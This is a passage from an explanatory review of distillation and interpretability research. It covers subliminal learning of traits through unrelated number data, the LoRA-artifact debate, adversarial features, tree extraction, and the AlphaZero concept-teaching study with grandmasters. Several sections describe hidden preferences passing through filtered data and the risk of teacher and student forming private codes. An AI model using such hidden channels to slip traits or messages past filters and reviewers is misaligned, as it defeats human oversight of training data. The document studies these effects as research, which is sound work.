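Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start with, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquires the trait. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some input, which can be anything. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If $\Delta$ is small, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error penalty and a step size of $\eta$, the student's first training step changes its weights by

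$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta \approx \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student's weights move towards the teacher's or at a right angle to that direction. If the teacher got its weights from a small step that reduced its error on some task, the student's step will also reduce its own error on that task or leave it unchanged.

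A hypothetical network with one hidden weight $w$ shows how this depends on the starting point. Its task score is $3w$, and it has a spare output of $2w$. Teacher and student both start at $w=1$. The teacher learns to raise its task score and ends at $w=1.5$, so its spare output rises from 2 to 3. The student trains only to match the spare output, so it must also move to $w=1.5$, and its task score rises from 3 to 4.5, just like the teacher's. Another student starts at $w=-1$ and has a spare output of $-2w$, which also starts at 2. To raise this output to 3, the student must move to $w=-1.5$, and its task score, still $3w$, falls from −3 to −4.5.

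Li and colleagues tested a real version with a small network for handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and 20 spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the first ten outputs, until it was 96.4% accurate. They then trained the student on images of random noise to match only the teacher's 20 spare outputs. The student was 75.16% accurate when tested on digits, although it had never seen a digit or a label in training. A student with different starting weights got 9.52%, about the same as guessing. The student learned less well from real images of digits than from noise, which is unlike how people learn.

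The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the later steps in a similar digit experiment. The pull towards the teacher's trait was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it helped the student acquire the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed this shift from the trained student, more than half of its new preference disappeared. They also extracted such a direction for each of 16 animals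 and added it to the original model. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, this had no effect on the model's preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in a model's large weight matrices. LoRA keeps those matrices fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

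*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA. Their Qwen model named the cat 9.5% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, it did so 10.7% of the time at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.4% at rank 128. For most animals, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, though the peak came at different ranks. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 8, the rate was 2.6% instead of 39.0% when the student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested without one. Blank and colleagues tested three language models and also found no effect from training all the weights.

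Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, replied in November that the rise and fall came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best learning rate depends on the rank, and when they tuned it for each rank, the effect weakened as the rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights free to change.

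Feng and colleagues then showed that other ways of restricting the student have the same effect as a low rank. At rank 256, a student trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference. With a penalty on large weight changes, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty, or more strongly. More data also helped, as long as the lists were new. Students without LoRA could acquire the preference, but they needed orders of magnitude more lists than rank-2 students. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while leaving the student coherent, so their figures show the maximum effect rather than the typical one.

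Other results also count against the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all its weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes students that were trained on 100,000 number lists and then showed the teacher's trait in images too. They became about 48 times as likely to give the teacher's favoured answer at LoRA rank 8, and about 31 times as likely at rank 256. Students with a preference for cats, trained by updating all their weights, also generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. The digit experiments did not use LoRA at all. So the effect is not an artifact of LoRA, although Nief and colleagues were right that its size depends heavily on the training set-up.

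Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions push the student towards simple explanations of the data, and that "love cats" may be a simpler change than adjusting thousands of number predictions one by one. If so, this weakens the argument that small networks and people should find the same short rules easy. Here the most limited students seem to find a short rule that no person could find in the same data. What counts as a simple change depends on the network's existing weights.

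### Images that teach networks but not people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had already shown something similar in images. The researchers altered photographs from CIFAR-10 so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough for a trained network to put each one in a different, randomly chosen category. They labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer, so the training set included clear pictures of dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

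In a second version, each category's label was always replaced with the same wrong one, so what people could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, whereas a person who studied the same pictures would have learned the wrong names. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that really help to predict the category but that people don't notice and tiny changes can reverse.

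Unlike a fondness for cats, these features are themselves hard for people to understand, which makes them false positives in the stronger sense. They also transfer between networks with different architectures and starting weights.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Goh (2019) argued in a published comment that faint traces of ordinary visible features could explain part of the 63.3%, though very little of the 43.7%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. These features may therefore reflect one way of training networks more than the images themselves. People are also slightly sensitive to them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed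 people pairs of altered images and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the image altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

Dataset distillation, another early example, compresses the training data rather than the teacher. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) replaced 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with ten artificial ones, one per digit. They adjusted the pixels until a network trained on the ten images did well on real digits. The images looked like noise, but a few training steps on them raised the network's accuracy from 13% to 94%.

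That result required the network to start from the same weights used to make the images. When Wang and colleagues designed images for networks with random starting weights, they needed more images and the networks were less accurate, but some of the images for a photograph collection had recognisable outlines, such as a ship's. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior*, later restricted the artificial images to ones that an image generator could produce. These images looked more like real pictures and were also better for training architectures that hadn't been used to make them. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) reports that individual distilled images contain meaningful information about their categories, but can't replace real data outside the standard training set-up. It seems that images made for one particular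 network can be meaningless to people, and that making them work for many networks tends to make them more readable.

### How common this is, and whether a different student helps

If that pattern is general, researchers could avoid many false positives by choosing a student unrelated to the teacher. Tang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on this for language models. They trained many students on number lists and compared each student's preference for the teacher's animal with that of control students. They counted a run as a clear success if the student's preference exceeded every control's.

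| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared starting point, as researchers had thought it did, but without one it is usually rare and small. Exceptions include a gain of 61.1 points, the largest with different starting weights and a different order of data.

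This is good news for ordinary distillation, because a smaller student can't have the same starting weights as its teacher. The strongest forms of the effect need a student the same size as the teacher, usually a copy of the same model. The experiments also use unusual teachers, which have a single strong preference and are told to let it influence every answer. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, the share of answers naming the cat fell from 90.8% to 34.3%, still far above the 3.2% for an unbiased model. Nobody has estimated how much of what students learn in everyday distillation comes from signals like these.

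Using a different model as the student does much less to keep a preference from passing when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them on the next-word probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own model. But people can read much of this signal, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to words for bears and related things, even where the text had nothing to do with animals. When the researchers excluded the names of animals from training, the effect fell sharply, and it almost disappeared in one pair of models of different sizes.

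Written text can also pass a preference between model families. In one case, a teacher that favoured a country or a religion answered everyday questions, and a filter removed every reference to the preference that a language model could detect. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation found that people and language models could often still identify the preference by reading the answers. So signals that pass between model families are more often ones that people can find, though not always.

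A control student is a useful check in either case. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preferences can shift during fine-tuning even when the teacher has none to pass on, so a change in the student isn't always something it learned from the teacher. For a chess concept, researchers could train one student on positions that illustrate the concept and another on the same teacher's moves in unrelated positions. If both pass the test, the first student's success is no evidence that the chosen positions would teach a person.

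Neither precaution addresses features that unrelated networks share, such as the non-robust image features that Ilyas and colleagues found, and the rules against coding tricks don't either. Non-robust features are less useful to networks that learn without labels, so a student trained by a different method might filter out more of them.

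## Distilling networks into rules and trees that people can read

A student network can pick up signals that nobody notices, because nobody can read its weights. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a student that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. If that student copies the teacher well, people can read the copied knowledge, but whether they can use it still has to be tested.

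### From a network to a tree

An early method, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box that answers questions. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tried it on four datasets, one of which had 303 heart patients with 13 features each. Starting from a network trained to predict heart disease, it works like this:

1. The algorithm runs the network on every patient and uses its predictions as the labels, in place of the true diagnoses.
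2. It picks the yes/no question that best separates the patients the network considers ill from the others. This question becomes the top of the tree.
3. Fewer and fewer patients are left on each branch as the tree grows, so the algorithm makes up new ones. It draws their features at random, keeps them consistent with the answers already given on that branch, and has the network label them. Each question then rests on at least 1,000 cases.
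4. It extends the tree where that could improve the copy most. Each endpoint $n$ gets the score $\mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the share of patients who end up there and fidelity is how often tree and network agree about them. An endpoint with 40% of the patients and 95% agreement scores 0.02. One with 10% of the patients and 60% agreement scores 0.04, so the algorithm splits it first.
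5. It stops when the network gives nearly all the patients at each endpoint the same label, or when the tree has 15 questions.
6. The researcher measures how often the tree agrees with the network on new patients, and then reads the tree.

A question may also take the form "are at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions true?", which keeps the tree short. The table compares the distilled trees with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

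| Data | Network's accuracy | Distilled tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Distilled tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The distilled trees lost at most three points of accuracy and were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. They could also be much smaller. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10, although TREPAN's questions were longer and contained 36 conditions in all. So a network can be a useful step towards a rule that people can read. But Craven and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by tree size and didn't test the trees on people.

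### What a smaller tree costs

The heart data came with features that doctors already had names for. Images don't, and Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let the tree learn its own questions. Each node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, a pattern of weights over the whole image $x$, and sends the image to the right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i)$$

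where $b_i$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction comes from the endpoint with the highest probability.

A tree eight levels deep classified 94.45% of handwritten digits correctly when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when the training targets also included a network's predictions. The network classified 99.21% correctly, so the distilled tree still made about four times as many errors.

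Some of the filters make sense as pictures. In a smaller tree, one node that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two areas where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect Four, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre, which Frosst and Hinton took as a discovery about the game. But a full tree eight levels deep has 255 filters, each with 784 weights when the input is a digit image, and they didn't check whether anyone else could make sense of them.

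Later work has mostly distilled policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The teacher is usually a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Policies are harder to copy because one wrong move can take the student into situations the teacher never meets. The DAGGER algorithm addresses this by letting the student play, recording the situations it reaches, and adding the teacher's choices for those situations to the training data.

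*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) improved on this with VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would greatly reduce the reward. The paper compared the smallest trees that reached a given score in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and the teacher gets 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
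|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, raising the score from 20 to 21 makes the tree six times as large, so someone who wants to understand the game would do better with the smaller tree. The trees also worked from seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of pixels. Trees that worked from pixels would be much harder to read.

The size of the tree varies widely with the task. A tree with a single question balances a pole on a moving cart perfectly. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

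Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten teachers into trees with at most 1,024 endpoints. Most of the trees came close to their teachers, and one did better. But the half-cheetah tree earned only 56% of its teacher's reward, and a tree for a walking robot earned 46%. They then pruned the trees by removing the nodes that the policy visited least, as long as the reward didn't fall too far. These are some of the stages for a task that involves landing a spacecraft:

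| Endpoints | Average reward | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 endpoints did better than the one with 116, though the rewards vary a lot around these averages, so the order may be partly luck. Still, anyone who had stopped pruning at 116 would have concluded that no small tree could work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that the shape of the tree matters too. Trees with up to 31 questions came closer to the teacher's reward when the algorithm could grow some branches longer than others.

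Some trees are too large for people to understand as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 questions per agent at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20, and says that the features these trees use most provide "an interpretable audit trail". *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't carry out the computations of deep trees like VIPER's. That seems too strong for a single decision, since a person can check 15 comparisons in a few minutes. But nobody could learn 1,800 questions or work out from them how the agent generally behaves.

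People can find and fix mistakes in a small tree, as well as follow its individual decisions. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and a program that checks logical formulas found a case where the tree would lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found the bad decision in the tree, added one node to correct it, and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't fail in that case, so understanding and repairing the tree wasn't the same as understanding the network.

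### How people cope with longer rules

Nearly all of this work assumes that trees with fewer nodes are easier to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a similar assumption for lists of rules. They wrote the rules by hand. The rules described invented aliens' tastes in food or reactions to medicine, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose something for the alien, to check a recommendation, or to say whether a change in the situation would affect the answer. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited, and the others were excluded mainly for failing the practice questions.

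When people answered correctly, each extra line in the rules added about one second to their response time. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that came up repeatedly, added about six seconds. Repeating the same conditions on several lines had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules named it and defined it separately. So naming intermediate steps makes rules look tidier but doesn't always help.

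None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. That is encouraging for short rules, but the longest list had only ten lines (plus any definitions), and Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), in which people predicted a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer. The number of endpoints in a tree is at best a rough guide to how hard the tree is to read, since new concepts slow people down much more than extra lines do. Ringer and Tokic make a similar point, and say that user studies are still necessary.

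Reading an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when it was tested.

### Planning strategies that fit in a few sentences

The most direct evidence comes from *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, in which Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) distilled optimal strategies into flowcharts and gave them to people. They used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths. Twelve places in the tree hide rewards or losses. The player can reveal any of them for $1 of game money, and has to decide which to reveal and when to stop.

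The teacher was an exact calculation of the best strategy, not a network, and by the researchers' count it covers more than 16 million possible states of knowledge. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, took 64 demonstrations of the strategy and searched for a short logical formula that would earn nearly as much. The formula could use any of 14,206 ready-made yes/no descriptions of a move. If the search failed, the algorithm dropped the group of moves that was hardest to describe and tried again. The researchers then translated the formula into a flowchart by hand.

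In one version of the game, the biggest rewards and losses are at the top of the tree. The flowchart for this version amounts to "look at the top places until you find a 48, then stop", and following it exactly earns 98% of the best possible score. The table shows this percentage for all three versions and the median results of people who played with and without the flowchart.

| Where the biggest values are | Flowchart's score (share of optimal) | Moves that match the flowchart, without → with it | People's score (share of optimal), without → with it |
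|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | 98% | 46.6% → 74.1% | 83.2% → 92.1% |
| First step | 94% | 44.7% → 65.7% | 75.8% → 81.1% |
| Same at every level | 75% | 33.5% → 54.0% | 42.9% → 66.5% |

The flowcharts clearly helped, although the improvement in score in the second version could be due to chance. The first two columns of figures give only weak support for the proxy claim. People followed a flowchart more closely when it captured more of the strategy, but there are only three strategies, and people who never saw a flowchart show the same order, so the pattern may just reflect how hard each version is. Scores improved most in the third version, where the flowchart captured the least, probably because people did so badly without it.

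Skirzyński and colleagues paid the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the other groups for their scores. The flowchart also stayed available throughout, so these experiments measured whether people could follow a strategy, not whether they had learned it. In a fourth experiment, with 440 people, players given flowcharts scored higher (a median of 20.10 points) than players told after each round whether their first move had been right (14.25). There was no clear difference in the easiest version.

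The wording of a strategy also affected how well people followed it. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) replaced the technical terms in the hardest of the three strategies with colours. They gave 21 people the flowchart and another 21 a two-sentence instruction for the same strategy. The flowchart group got 68.8% of their clicks right on average and took 31.6 seconds per round, while the instruction group got 85.2% right and took 21.0 seconds. People using the flowchart had to judge one move at a time, whereas the instruction specified what to do next. Testing only the flowchart would have underestimated how well people could follow the strategy.

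Becker and colleagues then automated turning formulas into instructions and tested the instructions on more realistic tasks with 109 people. In one task, people could reveal up to three interest rates before choosing between three mortgages. The advice was to start with the longest-term rates. People who received it chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who didn't. In a road-trip planning task, average scores rose from 237.4 to 276.3 with advice. Participants could ignore the advice, and their bonuses depended on their results, so this is better evidence than the flowchart experiments that people could use a distilled strategy.

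This still isn't evidence that people understood the advice. It remained on the screen, and Becker and colleagues say they can't tell whether people saw why it worked or simply followed it. Removing the advice and giving people a new task would have helped to settle this. People can apparently learn such strategies. Becker and colleagues describe earlier work in which a computer tutor corrected people's planning move by move, and people then planned better in a different environment. However, that tutor used praise and waiting times instead of written rules.

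### Simple knowledge that makes a large tree

A small tree that copies its teacher well is better evidence that people can understand the teacher than a small network that does the same, because people can at least use the tree. Failing to find such a tree is weak evidence that they can't, because some simple rules need large trees. For example, the panel from the section on learning theory has a light that is on when an odd number of its eight switches are on. The rule fits in one sentence, but a tree that tests one switch at a time needs 256 endpoints, because the answer is unknown until all eight have been tested. "At least five of these nine symptoms" is an even easier rule for people, and it takes 252 endpoints. TREPAN could express that rule as a single question, so the size of a tree depends on which questions the researcher allows, just as the length of Feldman's formulas depended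 on the logical words available.

The algorithm may also miss a small tree even when one exists. Most algorithms build a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that point. On the switch panel, no single question helps on its own, so they have no good basis for choosing the first one. *SPOT* (2025) warns that such methods can do arbitrarily badly in some cases, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees don't give the best trade-off between size and performance. Boix-Adserà's extraction method avoids this problem only when the network encodes the tree's steps.

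Skirzyński and colleagues' work contains a clear false negative of this kind. They compared AI-Interpret with a simpler algorithm that had to find one formula for all the demonstrations at once. Over 12 test problems, AI-Interpret found a usable formula in every run, while the simpler algorithm found one in only 27% of runs. With 64 demonstrations of the strategy for the second version of the game, the simpler algorithm failed every time. Yet people who saw AI-Interpret's flowchart for that strategy followed the strategy on about two thirds of their moves.

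A formula also can't express an idea that its vocabulary lacks. Researchers wrote the descriptions that AI-Interpret chose from, and Becker and colleagues expect that harder problems, such as chess, may need new descriptions. If a chess program like AlphaZero uses an idea that nobody has named, a tree built from familiar terms may miss it or need thousands of nodes to approximate it, even if a strong player could learn it from a few examples.

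## Experiments that teach the same concepts to networks and to people

People can learn an idea that has no name if they see enough examples of it. Student networks also learn from examples, so a researcher can show both the same examples and compare how well they do afterwards. Few researchers have done this. The attempt most relevant to the proxy claim used AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

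AlphaZero never saw a human game, but researchers accurately recovered many human chess concepts from its network's internal activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). The overlap is only partial, though. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. If a chess network has learned ideas that people lack, its deeper layers seem a good place to look for them.

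### How to find a concept that has no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network for concepts that were new to people, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights $v$, one for each unit in a layer, and that the weighted sum $v \cdot z$ of the units' activations $z$ is higher when the concept is present.

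AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search had settled on and compared it with a clearly worse line from the same tree. They then looked for weights that favour the chosen line at every step:

$$\min_{v} \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

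Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and the worse line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so the concept involves as few units as possible. (In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy every condition.)

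Suppose a layer has three units. At one step their activations are 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 2, 1 and 3 on the worse one, and the required margin is 1. The solution with the smallest total absolute weight puts 0.25 on the second unit and zero on the others. A real layer can have 16,384 units. Each position also supplies many conditions, because the researchers included worse lines that branch off a move or two later. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

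They looked for advanced ideas only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. To turn each list of weights into something a person could study, they searched for other positions in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. These positions and AlphaZero's continuations became the examples for teaching the concept.

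### A student network as a filter

The search produced many candidate concepts. Some were already well known, and others applied to a single position and so had nothing general to teach. Schut and colleagues used a student network to sort them, in a small-scale version of distillation:

1. They chose the student from the copies of AlphaZero saved during its training. It was the latest copy whose top move matched the finished program's on fewer than 20% of the test positions for the concept.
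2. They trained this student on some of the example positions, reducing the KL divergence between AlphaZero's move probabilities and the student's.
3. They tested it on example positions it hadn't seen, counting how often its top move was the same as AlphaZero's.
4. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help.

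In the reported results, students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. But the students trained on these examples also improved more on random positions, so the examples may have helped partly because they teach chess well regardless of the concept.

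This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links this figure to the rule for choosing the student, so the rejected concepts may include many that every saved copy already performed too well on, as well as those that a student failed to learn. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are impossible to teach.

A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the first $k$ directions of each set:

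$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

The first term is the error that remains when they use directions from human games, and the second is the error with directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the second error was smaller for every $k$ they tried. This picks out patterns that are rare in human games, but people may already know some of them, because a grandmaster may understand a plan and rarely get to use it.

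Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were four of the world's best players, all with current or former world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

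| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(For the last score, the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 44%, which would be 7 out of 16.) Altogether, the grandmasters' scores went from 25% to 47%. They rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

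One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black attacks it with a pawn and it retreats to e3 anyway. The detour weakens the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

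In another puzzle for that concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. They suggest that both use small tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces over the long term. So the grandmaster got better at using a concept that neither the player nor the researchers could define precisely. In the terms of the first section, this is evidence of learning to use an AI's knowledge, but it doesn't show much about whether people could explain or check that knowledge.

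The teaching failed for other concepts. The preprint describes one that a grandmaster didn't learn, and one comment was that the positions were "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do."

The overall improvement probably isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With so few puzzles per concept, scores vary a lot by chance. A grandmaster who solves a quarter of such puzzles and learns nothing would still score higher the second time on about a third of concepts and lower on another third. Across 13 concepts, that would be four or five rises and as many falls. The study found eight rises and two falls.

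Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each concept counts as one observation, an average gain of 0.85 with that split implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.3, but much less clearly so.

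An hour of looking at AlphaZero's strange moves may also have taught the grandmasters something more general than the concepts, which is to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players this strong are less open to the effect because they already look for such moves.

### A filter that nobody has checked

The AlphaZero study used a student network's ability to learn a concept as a proxy for people's ability to learn it. The study didn't test this proxy, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the network had learned. If any rise in score counts as a success, the grandmasters succeeded on eight of those 13 concepts, but nobody knows how often they would have succeeded on the rejected ones. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues caution that teaching an AI agent may differ from teaching people.

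Filling this gap with grandmasters would be expensive. Even if people learned none of the rejected concepts, luck alone would raise their scores on about a third of them. To reliably distinguish that third from the 62% in the study, using four puzzles before and four after, a researcher would need about 50 concepts that the student passed and 50 that it failed. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three or four concepts each, that means about 30 grandmasters. Using more puzzles per concept, or strong club players, would make the experiment more feasible, though club players might lack the background for ideas at this level.

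The study also had no control group of people, although Schut and colleagues tested the student network by comparing lessons about a concept with lessons from random positions. Showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess lesson with controls of this type. All the learners see recommended moves, but one group gets no explanation, another gets text that looks like an explanation but has no useful content, and a third gets a useful explanation. All three groups then solve new puzzles. The lessons cover basic tactics (forks and pins), and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

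Another weakness is that the student was an earlier version of the teacher. The theorem about subliminal learning describes a similar set-up, in which a student that starts from the teacher's old weights moves towards the teacher when trained on almost any input. The comparison with random positions removes some of this worry, because training on those should also move the student towards the teacher. But the student also trained on AlphaZero's probabilities for every move, while the grandmasters saw only lines of play. Given this extra information and its shared origin with the teacher, the student could easily have learned from details that no person would notice.

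The student was also not a smaller network, so its failures don't show what a learner with less capacity could absorb. The filter mainly checks that a concept's examples have something in common that carries over to new positions. A concept that applies to only one position can't be taught to anyone, so the check is useful before asking grandmasters to study a concept, but it is a much weaker test than the proxy claim requires.

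Researchers with enough human data don't need a student network. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses large records of past interactions to find puzzles that help people learn. But such records exist only for material that many people have already tried, so there are none for an AI's new ideas.

### Training the student before the teacher

AlphaZero had finished training before any student saw its moves, so teacher and student couldn't develop a private code. Milli and colleagues tested a way to prevent such codes when the teacher is a network that learns to choose its examples.

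In joint training, the teacher and student networks learn together. In sequential training, the student first learns from random true examples of each concept. The researchers then freeze the student and train the teacher to choose the most helpful examples for it.

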